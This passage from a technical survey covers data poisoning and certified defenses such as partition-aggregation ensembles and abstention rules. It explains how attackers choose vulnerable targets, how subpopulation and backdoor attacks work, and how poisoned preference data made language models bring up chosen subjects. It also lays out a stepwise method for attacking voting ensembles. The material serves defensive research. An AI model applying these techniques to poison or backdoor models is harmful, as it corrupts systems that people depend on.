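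The two extremes also make EPA look more precise than it is. For 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so EPA explained about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.51. The correlations for DPS were somewhat weaker, at −0.10 for gradient matching and −0.39 for bullseye polytope.

The finer measures matter because success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. Attacks on ships succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest wrong label and 93% with the easiest, so an attacker who will accept any mistake can choose the label as well as the image. For eight of the ten classes, δ was larger on average for the harder label, as expected. The same was true of τ, with a different pair of exceptions. Individual images varied a lot around these averages.

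An attacker who chooses the target well can succeed while altering far less of the training set. In a small test with ten images in each group, 70% of attacks on low-EPA images succeeded when the attacker altered only 0.1% of the training set. Attacks on high-EPA images had a similar success rate, 72.5%, when the attacker altered 5%, fifty times as much.

A single model's confidence was a poor substitute for these measures. In one comparison, a fully trained model was nearly 100% confident on both planes with high EPA and planes with somewhat lower EPA. But the attack caused 47% of the high-EPA planes to be misclassified as birds, compared with 91% of the lower-EPA planes.

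None of these models had a certified defense, so applying the ranking to voting ensembles is an inference. It's plausible because EPA resembles a vote share in that it measures how often separately trained models classify the image correctly. But Xu and colleagues attribute EPA's failure on TinyImageNet to underfitting, since the dataset has only 500 training images per class. With 50 base models on CIFAR-10, each sees only about 100 images per class, so EPA could fail for them too if underfitting is the cause.

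The attacks also used budgets far above any that 50 base models can certify. Checking whether low-EPA images have narrow vote gaps would be easy and more informative than extrapolating from attacks on undefended networks.

### How a defender can use the same information

Xu and colleagues recommend that defenders rank their inputs too and give the most vulnerable ones extra protection, such as manual inspection, a check for disagreement within an ensemble, or a certified defense. They acknowledge that attackers could also use the ranking, but argue that attackers could always find easy targets by trying many attacks, and that the ranking only reduces the effort required.

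Partition aggregation produces a vote gap with each prediction, even for inputs that nobody has seen before. The defender can use these gaps to rank inputs, and the system can send the ones with small radii to a person or a second model.

However, a ranking made after the attack can be misleading. Xu and colleagues assume that the defender can train a model on clean data. If the training set already contains the poison, the target may look safe, as in the earlier example where ten poisons left the attacker's label with a radius of 6. Checking inputs with narrow vote margins can miss a target where the attacker's label leads by a wide margin.

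*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) presents a method for finding which input a past attack targeted. The method estimates how strongly each training example influenced a given prediction and looks for groups of examples with unusually high influence. Standard estimates understate the influence of examples that the model already fits well, and correcting for this often improved the estimates by a factor of ten or more.

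A defender who knows the target can repair that prediction and also learn what the attacker wanted, which helps in judging the risk and may help analysts identify the attacker. Hammoudeh and Lowd leave open whether target identification can be combined with certified guarantees. The two could complement each other, because a certificate limits the effect a given number of poisons can have, while their method looks for evidence of poisoning that has already happened.

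### Attacks on whole groups

A spammer may want every message of a certain kind to pass the spam filter, including messages they haven't written yet. Jagielski and colleagues call this a subpopulation attack. The attacker tries to lower accuracy on a group of similar inputs without changing it elsewhere. They don't need to know the exact inputs in advance.

The attacker can define the group by known features, such as age and sex, or let an algorithm find clusters of inputs that a neural network represents similarly. Jagielski and colleagues compared the two methods on US census data, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They poisoned the training data with mislabeled examples from the target group, adding twice as many as the group had members. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 percentage points in the five worst-hit demographic groups and 36.7 points in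 the five worst-hit clusters. An attacker who can accept any cluster as the target therefore does much better than one who wants to hit a particular demographic group. However, these figures overstate what a real attacker could expect, because Jagielski and colleagues picked the worst groups after seeing the results.

The attacks need more poison than today's image certificates usually cover. The 62-point loss on CIFAR-10 took about 180 inserted images in a training set of 25,000. On a dataset of faces, 38 insertions into a training set of 7,000 reduced accuracy by 38.5 points on the worst five groups and by 2.9 points on everyone else. Defenses that remove suspicious training examples gave uneven protection. A defense called TRIM eliminated a 48-point loss on one group of faces, but on another group the loss rose from 24 to 26 points.

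An attacker targeting specific images also succeeds more often when those images are similar. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching with 500 poisoned images to try to get 30 CIFAR-10 images misclassified at once. They succeeded with 13.4% of the images when all 30 came from one cluster and 7.2% when the 30 were chosen at random from one class. This supports the suspicion that vulnerable inputs cluster, at least in undefended networks.

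It's hard to tell which groups are vulnerable. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked 2,736 demographic groups in the census data, leaving out those that the clean model already got mostly wrong. For each group, they looked for the smallest number of poisons that would make a linear classifier misclassify half of its members. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy or loss on the group predicted this number.

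A fourth quantity did predict how many poisons an attack needs. Rose and colleagues looked for models that misclassify at least half of the group and otherwise fit the clean data as well as possible, then measured how much worse these models fit that data than the original model. If the difference is small, the model can change its answer for the group without changing much else, and the attack needs few poisons. A group close to the boundary between two classes can still take many poisons if confidently classified examples surround it, because any shift in the boundary will also misclassify some of them. In one artificial dataset, two groups had about the same size and distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, yet attacking one took twice as many poisons as attacking the other.

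This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that images which models classify reliably are harder to poison. Both findings may be right, since the experiments differ in almost every respect (groups versus single images, linear classifiers versus deep networks). But the apparent conflict is another reason to be careful about applying a ranking from one kind of model to another. Still, the loss difference and the poisoning distance both measure how much a clean model would have to change to give the wrong answer.

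Larger models seem to be more exposed. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text datasets and found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable to subpopulation attacks. They suggest that large models memorise small groups and treat each separately. In the extreme case, a learner gives every member of a group the most common label in the group's training data. If the group has 40 examples, an attacker who relabels 21 of them controls the answer for the whole group, however large the rest of the dataset is. Jagielski and colleagues proved a similar result and concluded that no purely algorithmic defense can protect such learners. Real models are less extreme. In their experiments, no group fell to 0% accuracy, even when the poisons outnumbered the group two to one.

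### What learning theory says about targeted attacks

The experiments do not show whether a defender could avoid the problem by collecting more data. Gao and colleagues proved that this depends on how fast the attacker's budget grows with the size of the training set.

Partitioning and voting works if the attacker's budget b, the number of examples the attacker can replace, grows more slowly than the training set. In the simplest version of the proof, the defender splits m examples into √(bm) parts. If b is the square root of m, then with 10,000 examples and 100 replacements, there are 1,000 parts of 10 examples each, and the attacker can reach 10% of them. With 100 million examples and 10,000 replacements, there are a million parts of 100 examples each, and the attacker can reach only 1%. As the training set grows, the base models get better and the poisoned share of the vote gets smaller,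 so the certified fraction approaches 100%. The proof assumes that some classifier of the type being learned could get every input right.

For any finite training set, the theorem still allows a small share of inputs to be uncertified. Gao and colleagues define the attacker's success as an average over randomly drawn test inputs, with a separate attack designed for each. This average fits an attacker whose target is fixed. But if 5% of inputs are uncertified, an attacker who would accept any of 20 independently drawn inputs as a target has a 64% chance that at least one is uncertified.

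If the attacker can change a constant share of the data, however small, more data doesn't help on some problems. Gao and colleagues construct one from two parallel circles in three-dimensional space, with every point on the upper circle labelled +1 and every point on the lower circle labelled −1. A plane separates the circles perfectly, so the clean problem is easy. To attack a point, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle, straight through the midpoint between the two circles. A different plane then fits the data perfectly. The same data could come from an unpoisoned problem with that plane as its answer, so a learner that is good at such problems will get the target wrong.

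They also tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and neural networks on real data, and found that methods with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Dropout and L2 regularization, two common ways to reduce overfitting, didn't help. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) extends the theory by studying the error rates that learners with unlimited computing power can achieve.

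In the circle example, the same attack works on every point of both circles, even though the clean classifier classifies them all correctly, so the attacker has no reason to look for a weak input.

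## Whether an uncertified input can in fact be changed

The voting certificate assumes that inserting or deleting one training sample is enough to switch a base model's vote. If switching each vote took ten such changes, an attack on an input with a radius of 3 would require 40 changes instead of four.

The minimum number of training-set changes needed to alter the prediction can therefore be anywhere above the radius. A better proof can raise the lower bound on this number, and a successful attack sets an upper bound. Researchers have made good progress on the proofs, at least against label flips, but have done much less work on attacks against voting ensembles.

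### Pricing each base model

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* replaces the worst-case assumption with a measured number of label flips needed to change each base model's prediction. Its method, EnsembleCert, covers attackers who can only flip labels, so the attack budget is the number of labels flipped.

For base model i and class c, let ρ(i, c) be the smallest number of labels in part i that the attacker must flip to make that model vote for c. If the model already votes for c, ρ(i, c) is 0. The attacker looks for the set of new votes that changes the ensemble's output with the fewest total label flips, and the certified radius is that total minus one.

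Checking every combination of votes would take far too long, but two observations make the problem manageable. One is that the defender only has to find the cheapest way for some rival to overtake the current winner. If a third class ends up in front instead, the output has still changed, and at the same price. The other is that each base model has few sensible options once the rival is fixed:

- A model that votes for the winner can stay put, switch to the rival (which narrows the gap by 2), or switch to whichever other class is cheapest (which narrows it by 1).
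- A model that votes for a third class can stay put or switch to the rival, which narrows the gap by 1.
- A model that already votes for the rival stays put.

Picking one option per model to close the gap with the least poisoning is a form of the knapsack problem. Standard methods solve it for each rival in time that grows with the square of the number of base models.

Suppose five base models choose between classes A, B and C, and ties go to the earlier letter.

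| Base model | Vote | Flips to make it vote B | Flips to make it vote C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 5 |

A beats B by three votes to two. Moving one vote from A to B would change the output, so the black-box radius, which uses only the votes, is 0. The easiest vote to move from A to B is model 1's, which takes seven label flips in its data. But the attacker can instead switch model 1 to C with two flips and model 2 to C with three. A then has one vote, B and C have two each, and B wins the tie. No attack needs fewer than these five flips, so the white-box radius, which also uses the number of flips needed to change each base model's vote, is 4.

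The defender needs the whole table, because someone who checked only the moves from A to B would have certified six flips, when five are enough.

### Finding the costs without retraining

For an ordinary neural network, computing ρ exactly would require knowing the result of training under every possible relabelling. The same paper offers a shortcut, ScaLabelCert, which relies on a known equivalence between infinitely wide neural networks and kernel methods. Kernel methods classify an input by adding up the training labels, each weighted by how similar its example is to the input.

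In the two versions that ScaLabelCert uses, the weights depend on the training images but not on their labels, though for the support vector machine this holds only when regularization is strong enough. Flipping a label therefore changes one term of the sum, and in a two-class task the attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. Suppose the contributions add up to 10. Each flip turns a contribution from plus to minus, so the flipped ones must add up to more than 5. If the largest are 3, 2 and 1, the attacker needs three flips.

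With more than two classes, the exact amount of poisoning needed to force a prediction of one particular class is hard to compute. ScaLabelCert instead calculates lower and upper bounds, and in the experiments the ensemble radii based on the two were nearly the same. For a single model without partitioning, the radius is exact.

The equivalence is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The output of a finite network whose narrowest layer has w units differs from the kernel method's by an amount on the order of ln(w)/√w, with high probability. This difference shrinks as the network gets wider, but a radius computed this way still isn't an exact certificate for a network of ordinary size.

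### How much the vote count can miss

The table gives the main results for kernel regression. Its medians are over correctly classified images only, whereas Levine and Feizi compute theirs over the whole test set.

| Dataset | Regularization (λ) | Parts | Median certified label flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 356 |
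| MNIST | 0.1 | 1,200 | 82 |

The clearest evidence that an uncertified input can be safe comes from an ensemble of ten base models on CIFAR-10. A certificate based only on the models' votes can never cover more than five flips, so at a budget of six it would leave every image uncertified. Yet half of the correctly classified images provably withstand 219 flips.

However, the result depends on strong regularization, which limits the influence of any one label. When λ was 0.01 on CIFAR-10, analysing the inside of the base models added little, and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. The classifiers were also simple. The one for CIFAR-10 had one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. They used features that another network had learned from the unlabelled training images, which is safe only if the attacker can't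 change those images.

The white-box and black-box radii converge as the parts get smaller. With 10 parts, each CIFAR-10 base model trains on 5,000 images, or about 500 per class, and one wrong label has little effect. With 1,000 parts, it trains on 50 images, about five per class, and one wrong label can decide its vote. Once enough base models switch after a single flip, the assumption behind the voting certificate holds, and the knapsack calculation gives the same answer as the vote count. The radius may therefore be close to the number of labels an attacker must flip when there are 1,000 parts, but it is a poor estimate of that number when there are 10.

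Partitioning can even make a classifier easier to attack. A single support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified images at 1,000 label flips, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles had none beyond 500. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, an unpartitioned kernel regression model certified nearly 80% of images at a budget where the best ensemble certified none.

For networks of ordinary width, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* computes an interval for each model parameter at every training step that contains every value a poisoned dataset could produce. A prediction is certified if its class has the highest score throughout these intervals. The method usually takes less than twice as long as normal training, but the intervals are loose because they allow for the worst poisoning of every parameter at once, which no single dataset could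 achieve. They also widen with each step. Useful guarantees often require unusually large batches or few passes over the data, and they are weaker with more than two classes. On MNIST label flips, the method never outperformed partition aggregation with 3,000 base models, so failing this certificate is only weak evidence that an input is vulnerable.

The intervals can still help inside an ensemble. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* used them to estimate the costs for linear networks of finite width on CIFAR-10. Even these loose estimates certified substantially more than the votes alone. The calculation was so slow, however, that the experiment covered only small numbers of parts.

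### Why insertions may be cheaper than label flips

An attacker who can flip labels has to work with the images already in the training set, but one who can insert examples has an easier option, which is to add a copy of the target image with the wrong label.

Neural networks can usually fit every example in a small training set, including mislabelled ones. A base model that has learned to label a copy of the target "dog" will very probably label the target "dog" too. The attacker can slightly change a few pixels so that different copies are assigned to different parts of the training data. If each copy changes one vote to "dog", the attack needs exactly one more copy than the certified radius, so the voting certificate is tight.

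This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it requires an attacker who knows the exact target and can choose the labels. A spammer who hasn't written the email yet can't insert a copy of it into the training data. If annotators label the training data correctly, copies of the target would help the defender. In both cases, the attacker needs the base models to generalize from the poisons to the target, which may take many more poisons.

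The attacker also needs to get the copies into the right parts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, object to the common assumption that this is easy. They replace the plain pixel sum with a randomly weighted sum. An attacker who knows the weights can still try variants of an image until one lands in the desired part, which takes about k attempts on average. If the weights stay secret, the copies land in random parts.

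In the earlier example with 24 votes for class 3, 17 for class 5 and 9 for class 1, four well-placed poisons could change the label. With random placement, some copies would go to models that already vote for class 5, and others would take votes from class 1. Even if every copy made its model vote for class 5, the attacker would need about eight on average. A secret hash would therefore roughly double the number of poisons needed in this example, but it wouldn't make the attack impractical.

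### What happens when someone attacks an ensemble

Wang and Feizi tested partition aggregation against backdoors on ImageNet64×64, a collection of about 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. They put a black square in the middle of randomly chosen training images and changed the labels of those images to class 0. They then put the same square on the validation images and measured how many the model assigned to class 0.

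| Altered training images | Size of square (pixels) | Single model | 3 parts | 16 parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 16 × 16 | 70.27% | 54.20% | 22.51% |
| 128 | 16 × 16 | 95.04% | 90.78% | 83.50% |
| 384 | 16 × 16 | 98.27% | 97.56% | 97.25% |
| 1,281 | 1 × 1 | 67.36% | 15.45% | 0.35% |
| 3,843 | 1 × 1 | 80.89% | 75.04% | 2.13% |

With sixteen base models, a certificate can cover at most eight insertions or deletions. Altering 32 images counts as 64, because each alteration is one deletion and one insertion, so no validation image had a certificate against even the smallest of these attacks. Even so, more than three quarters of the validation images did not receive the attacker's label. With the large square as the trigger, almost all of them did once 384 images were altered, while a single-pixel trigger mostly failed even with ten times as many.

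However, an image that wasn't labeled class 0 didn't necessarily get the right label. The ensemble of 16 classified only 18% of clean images correctly, compared with 53% for the single model.

Wang and Feizi attribute the protection to what they call poisoning overfitting, in which an attack becomes less successful when the training set shrinks, even if the percentage of poison stays the same. When 32 altered images are split across 16 parts, each part gets about two, among some 80,000 clean ones. A base model can memorize those two without learning that a black square means class 0. With 384 altered images, each part gets about 24, which is apparently enough for the model to learn the rule.

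A backdoor has to work on images that the model has never seen, so it fails if the model only memorizes the poisoned training images. Memorization probably wouldn't stop an attacker who inserts mislabelled copies of a single target, because memorizing those copies teaches the model the wrong label for that target. The backdoor results are therefore poor evidence about the attacker that pointwise certificates are meant to stop.

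Ensembles of language models have also resisted an existing attack. Ghitu and Wicker used an attack that alters 10% of the preference data (the human comparisons used to teach a model which answers people prefer) to make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They tested three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, four subjects and two levels of randomness in the output. In all 24 combinations, the attack succeeded less often against an ensemble of 20 than against a single model. The highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.73%.

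Poisoning overfitting may explain part of this drop, since each base model still received about 10% poisoned data but a twentieth as many poisoned examples. The vote may also explain some of it, because the attack never succeeded even half the time against a single model, and models that bring up Tesla at different points in an answer would outvote one another. An attacker who wanted one particular answer to one known prompt could concentrate the poison on it, but this experiment didn't test that.

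Gosch and colleagues attacked an ensemble of 800 graph networks by choosing edges that would damage a single network and adding them to the ensemble's training graph. Accuracy barely changed. They say this is because the attack wasn't designed for an ensemble and because partitioning spreads the harmful edges over many base models.

All three experiments used attacks that ignored both the partition and the vote, and nobody appears to have published one that accounts for them. Gosch and colleagues call developing such attacks an open problem. The usual gradient-based methods would have to differentiate through the partitioning and the training of every base model, and Gosch and colleagues know of no established way to do this.

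### Presumed lost or simply unknown

Because such attacks are missing, the success rates above can't establish that uncertified inputs are safe; a low rate might only mean that the attacker used the wrong attack. This is a good reason to assume, when setting a security guarantee, that an attack on any uncertified input will succeed, especially if attackers may know the exact target and insert examples with any label.

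Treating uncertified inputs as lost works less well for estimating actual risk or choosing between defenses. Measured by EnsembleCert, the ensemble of ten on CIFAR-10 withstands more label flips than the ensemble of 1,000, even though counting votes alone can't certify the smaller ensemble for a budget of six. A defender who worries mainly about corrupted labels and picks the number of parts by counting votes could end up with many fragile base models and a less robust classifier.

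Whether to presume that an uncertified input can be changed therefore depends on the attack. For label flips against a few large, strongly regularized base models, the input is often safe well beyond its black-box radius. For mislabelled copies of a known target, it is probably vulnerable close to its radius. Poisons with correct labels fall somewhere in between, but we can't infer where from the attacks on undefended networks described earlier.

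An evaluator could narrow this gap by using the structure of EnsembleCert to build an attack:

1. Sample uncertified inputs with different vote gaps, and rebuild the ensemble with the same data, hash function and seeds.
2. For each base model and each class it doesn't vote for, search for the fewest poisons that make it vote for that class. If the threat allows chosen labels, start with mislabelled copies of the target. If it doesn't, use attacks such as gradient matching.
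3. Solve the knapsack problem with these costs. They come from attacks that worked, so each is at least as high as the true minimum, and the total is an upper limit on the cost of changing the ensemble's output.
4. Insert the chosen poisons, retrain the affected parts and count the votes again.

This avoids the obstacle that Gosch and colleagues describe, because the evaluator attacks one base model at a time instead of the whole ensemble. With 50 base models and ten classes, this takes up to 450 searches per input, but each base model trains on only about 1,000 images. The evaluator should also repeat the test with the poisons placed at random, to see how much a secret hash function would help.

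The results should list, for each input, the certified radius and the fewest poisons known to change the prediction. If the radius is 3 and an attack with 4 poisons works, then 4 is the minimum. If the smallest known attack uses 30, an attack with 4 to 29 poisons might still work, and a failed search in that range doesn't prove otherwise. An average success rate over all uncertified inputs would hide which ones take the fewest poisons to change.

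## What it costs to force a tie or an abstention

Many systems can abstain, which means they decline to label an input and leave it to a fallback such as a human reviewer or a second model. Some attackers need only an abstention, and forcing one can take far fewer poisons than forcing a wrong label.

### Tie rules

Suppose 50 base models give 24 votes to one class and 16 to another, with the remaining ten spread over other classes. An attacker can force a tie at 20 with four poisons if each moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. What the attacker achieves then depends on the tie rule.

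| Tie rule | After 4 poisons | After 5 poisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower index wins, and the original winner has it | Original label | Wrong label |
| Lower index wins, and the runner-up has it | Wrong label | Wrong label |
| Abstain | No label | Wrong label |

Levine and Feizi point out that breaking ties by a fixed class order, as they do, can raise the certified radius by up to one compared with counting every tie as a loss. If the ensemble in the example abstains on ties instead, it is certified to keep the same output under up to three poisons and to avoid a wrong label under up to four.

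The index rule protects lower-numbered classes slightly better than others, even though the numbering is usually arbitrary. In a task with two classes, the defender can choose the order deliberately. If spam is class 0 and legitimate email is class 1, the filter treats every tied email as spam. An odd number of base models prevents ties when there are two classes, but not when there are more.

A difference of one poison can affect many inputs if their votes are nearly unanimous. On the GTSRB traffic signs, Wang and colleagues certified 14.27% of the images with 50 base models at a budget of 24, just below the largest possible radius of 25. To be certified at this budget, an image needs at least 49 votes for the correct class. If it has exactly 49, 24 poisons can create a 25–25 tie, so the certificate depends on whether the one dissenting model voted for a class with a lower or higher index.

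With Finite Aggregation and d = 32, the certified fraction rose to 17.61%. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra improvement at this budget to fewer ties. The ensemble now has 1,600 base models, so the vote share can take many values close to 98%, and fewer images get exactly 98%.

The other settings partly support this explanation. With d = 8 and d = 16, Finite Aggregation certified slightly fewer images than plain partition aggregation at a budget of 15 but more at a budget of 24, so the comparison does seem to change near the top of the range. However, the certified fraction at 24 fell from 16.83% with d = 8 to 15.42% with d = 16, and it should have risen steadily with d if ties were the only influence. Each setting's different base models probably account for some of the differences.

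Wang and colleagues also give a toy example in which six base models cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". A single poison turns a cat vote into a dog vote, which ties the two classes at two votes each.

In the Finite Aggregation version, twelve base models cast six votes for "cat" and two for each of the other classes. Each part of the data now trains two neighbouring base models, and in this example neighbours never both vote for "cat". One poison can therefore remove at most one cat vote while adding two dog votes, which leaves "cat" ahead by five to four. There is no tie because the poison reduces the lead by only a quarter of the twelve votes, compared with a third of the votes in the six-vote version.

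### Refusing close votes

A defender may want to abstain on close votes as well as exact ties. Suppose the system abstains whenever the vote gap between the two leading classes is at most t. With t = 0, it abstains only on ties. Let m be the vote gap without an attack.

Each poison changes the gap by at most 2. To force an abstention, the attacker has to reduce the gap from m to t. To force a wrong answer, they have to close the gap completely and then put the rival at least t + 1 votes ahead. The costs in poisons are therefore

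abstention: ⌈(m − t) / 2⌉

wrong answer: ⌈(m + t + 1) / 2⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The formulas assume that the system answers when there is no attack, so m must be larger than t. With 24 votes against 16, m is 8, and the costs are as follows.

| Abstain if the gap is at most | Poisons to force an abstention | Poisons to force a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
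| 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 |

The number of poisons needed to force a wrong answer and the number needed to force an abstention always add up to m + 1, in this case 9. Raising the threshold increases the first number and reduces the second by the same amount. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm an abstention does. The defender also loses answers without any attack, because with t = 4 the system abstains on every input whose gap is 4 or less.

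These poison counts are lower limits for any attack on a plain voting ensemble, and they follow directly from the vote count. An attack succeeds with exactly this many poisons only if every base model it touches votes the way the attacker wants and every poison lands in a different part. The formulas also assume that the rival is the runner-up, so an attacker who wants the label of a class further behind may need more poisons.

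As we saw with label flips, changing one base model's vote can take many changes to its training data. Forcing an abstention and forcing a wrong answer then both take more changes, but not necessarily in proportion, since the attacker would start with the votes that take the fewest changes to switch. For m = 8 and t = 4, an abstention needs only the two easiest votes, while a wrong answer needs seven. The true ratio of changes needed for a wrong answer to those needed for an abstention could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

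Suppose the winner leads by an odd number of votes, such as 24 to 17. Three poisons that each move a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduce the lead to 21 to 20. A fourth can move another vote to the runner-up, which produces a wrong label, or to a third class, which produces a tie at 20. Either outcome takes four poisons. With only two classes, an odd gap can't become a tie, so the formula for abstention doesn't apply.

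The formulas don't apply to the Run-Off Election either, because an attacker can interfere in both rounds. To make a run-off system abstain on close votes, the defender would have to choose which round the threshold applies to and recalculate the poison counts in Rezaei and colleagues' certificate with that threshold.

### Answering only when the radius is large enough

The defender can use the certificate to set the threshold. They pick a budget b, and the system answers only if the certified radius is at least b. They have to compute this radius from the training data they received, which may already contain poison.

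If the attacker used at most b poisons, the rule still guarantees that every answer the system gives is the one the clean ensemble would have given. A certificate computed on poisoned data also covers the clean training set if that set lies within the radius. Each insertion or deletion can be undone in one step, so the clean set is at most b steps from the received one.

The argument makes no assumption about the clean radius, so it covers every input, including those with a radius of 0. Even an attacker who can target any uncertified input can't use b poisons to turn a right answer into a wrong one. They can still force refusals or wait for inputs that the clean ensemble already gets wrong.

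The guarantee ends when the attacker uses more than b poisons. In the earlier example, ten poisons left the attacker's label with a radius of 6. A system with b = 6 would return that label, while one with b = 10 would abstain.

However, the rule does not guarantee an answer. Let R be an input's radius on the clean data. Each poison narrows the gap by at most 2, which lowers the radius by at most 1, so after b poisons the radius is still at least R − b. The system is therefore certain to answer if R − b ≥ b, that is, if R ≥ 2b.

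If R is smaller than 2b, an attacker who controls the votes they touch can push the radius below b and force a refusal. For an input that the system would otherwise answer, this takes R − b + 1 poisons, so a single poison is enough when R = b.

A wrong answer takes at least R + b + 1 poisons. The attacker needs R + 1 to get outside the radius where the clean label is guaranteed, and b more to give the new label a radius of b. In the example with 24 votes against 16, R is 4 if the winner has the lower index. With b = 2, an abstention then takes three poisons and a wrong answer takes seven.

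The next table shows how this would affect the inputs that plain partition aggregation classifies correctly, as percentages of the whole test set. Wang and colleagues don't report these shares, which come from subtracting the certified fractions in their results at budgets b and 2b.

| Ensemble | b | Refused even without an attack | Answered, but an attack could force a refusal | Certain to be answered correctly |
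| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 5 | 12.08 | 11.63 | 46.44 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 10 | 23.71 | 27.08 | 19.36 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 250 | 10 | 11.53 | 10.30 | 34.01 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 250 | 20 | 21.83 | 15.02 | 18.99 |
| GTSRB, k = 50 | 5 | 6.48 | 8.17 | 74.15 |
| MNIST, k = 1200 | 100 | 3.64 | 5.66 | 86.45 |
| MNIST, k = 1200 | 200 | 9.30 | 24.67 | 61.78 |

On CIFAR-10 with 50 base models, 58.07% of images are classified correctly with a radius of at least 5, but only 46.44% are guaranteed a correct answer when b is 5. That share falls to 19.36% when b is 10. When b is 13 or more, no image is guaranteed an answer, because that would require a radius of at least 26 and the largest possible radius is 25.

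The requirement also changes which ensemble is better. At a budget of 10, the ensemble of 50 has a slightly higher certified fraction than the ensemble of 250 (46.44% against 44.31%). But if the system has to keep answering under attack, the larger ensemble guarantees correct answers on 34.01% of images, compared with 19.36% for the smaller one. A defender who plans to abstain on small radii therefore has reason to consider more base models than they would choose from the usual certified fraction.

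The threshold doesn't have to equal the attack budget the defender expects. If the system requires a radius of b and the attacker uses a ≤ b poisons, an answer is guaranteed when the clean radius is at least a + b. With a threshold of 10 and an attack of 5 poisons, that means a clean radius of at least 15, and the ensemble of 50 is guaranteed to answer correctly on 33.46% of CIFAR-10 images. The higher threshold protects against a larger attack than expected, but a threshold of 5 would have raised the share to 46.44%.

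The proof that every answer matches the clean ensemble's also works for Finite Aggregation, whose certificate holds for any pair of training sets. The claim that a clean radius of 2b guarantees an answer would need a separate proof, because it relies on each poison lowering the computed radius by at most one. This is easy to show for plain voting, but Finite Aggregation's radius also depends on how the votes are distributed among base models that share data, and poison can change that distribution.

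### Why the radius has to double

No abstention rule that offers the same guarantee could avoid the factor of two. Suppose that some training set 2b changes away from the clean one would make the ensemble return a different label. If an attacker makes half of these changes, the received data is b changes away from both training sets, and either could be the clean one.

Giving the first label would break the system's guarantee if the second training set was the clean one, and vice versa, so the system has to abstain. This argument doesn't depend on how the radius is computed. A tighter certificate might prove a radius of at least 2b for more inputs, but if 2b changes can actually alter an input's label, an attacker could still force an abstention on that input with only b changes.

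Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, found the same doubling for a stronger guarantee. Their learner returns a label and a level η, and the label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker altered at most a share η of the training examples, counting each altered example once. A voting certificate guarantees only that the label is unchanged.

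To make this stronger promise, Balcan and colleagues assume that the correct labels follow some rule from a known class, such as all flat boundaries between two groups of points. Their learner considers every rule in the class that gets at most a share η of the received labels wrong. The true rule must be among them, because it can be wrong only on examples the attacker altered. If all of these rules agree on the test input, their common label is correct.

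The learner can find the largest suitable η by fitting the data twice, once with the test input forced into each class. Suppose the best rule that labels the input 0 fits all 1,000 training examples, while the best rule that labels it 1 gets 30 of them wrong. The learner answers 0 with η = 2.9%, because any rule that answers 1 gets at least 3% of the examples wrong. If both rules fit equally well, it abstains. Rose and colleagues used a similar quantity to predict which groups are easy to poison. Both quantities depend on how much worse a model must fit the data to give a different answer.

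Under this assumption, Balcan and colleagues determined exactly which inputs can keep an answer at level η. An input can do so if all rules that disagree with the true rule on at most a fraction 2η of the clean examples agree on that input. The proof that no learner can do better uses the same halfway point. If another rule disagrees with the true one on 20 of 1,000 examples, the attacker relabels ten of the 20. The data is then consistent with a 1% attack under either rule, so the learner can't safely choose between them.

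This result covers every learner with their guarantee, whether or not it uses voting. In one favourable case, with flat boundaries in nine dimensions and points spread evenly over a ball, the learner can still answer confidently on over 80% of points when 1% of a sufficiently large dataset is poisoned. However, nobody knows a class of rules that contains a perfect classifier of photographs and is small enough to be useful. Balcan and colleagues also treat the case where no rule is perfect, but there the learner can make a mistake if every rule with low error makes the same one.

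The defender usually doesn't know the clean radius, so they may not be able to tell which inputs meet the 2b requirement. They can instead use a stricter test, which is whether an input has a radius of at least 3b on the received data. Any two training sets that an attacker could produce with b poisons are at most 2b changes apart, because each is within b changes of the clean set. An input that passes the test therefore has a radius of at least b on every set that the attacker could have produced, and the system will answer in all of these cases.

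Balcan and colleagues prove a condition with the same factor of three. They suggest using it to decide whether a system is ready for deployment, for example in federated learning, where many parties hold parts of the training data. An attacker who controls some of these parties might be able to make the system retrain at any time, so checking its current answers wouldn't be enough.

If the received data gave the same radii as Wang and colleagues' experiment, the ensemble of 50 could pass this test at b = 5 and classify correctly for 33.46% of CIFAR-10 images. At b = 10, the test requires a radius of 30, and the ensemble could not pass it for any image.

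### Refusals from a failed statistical test

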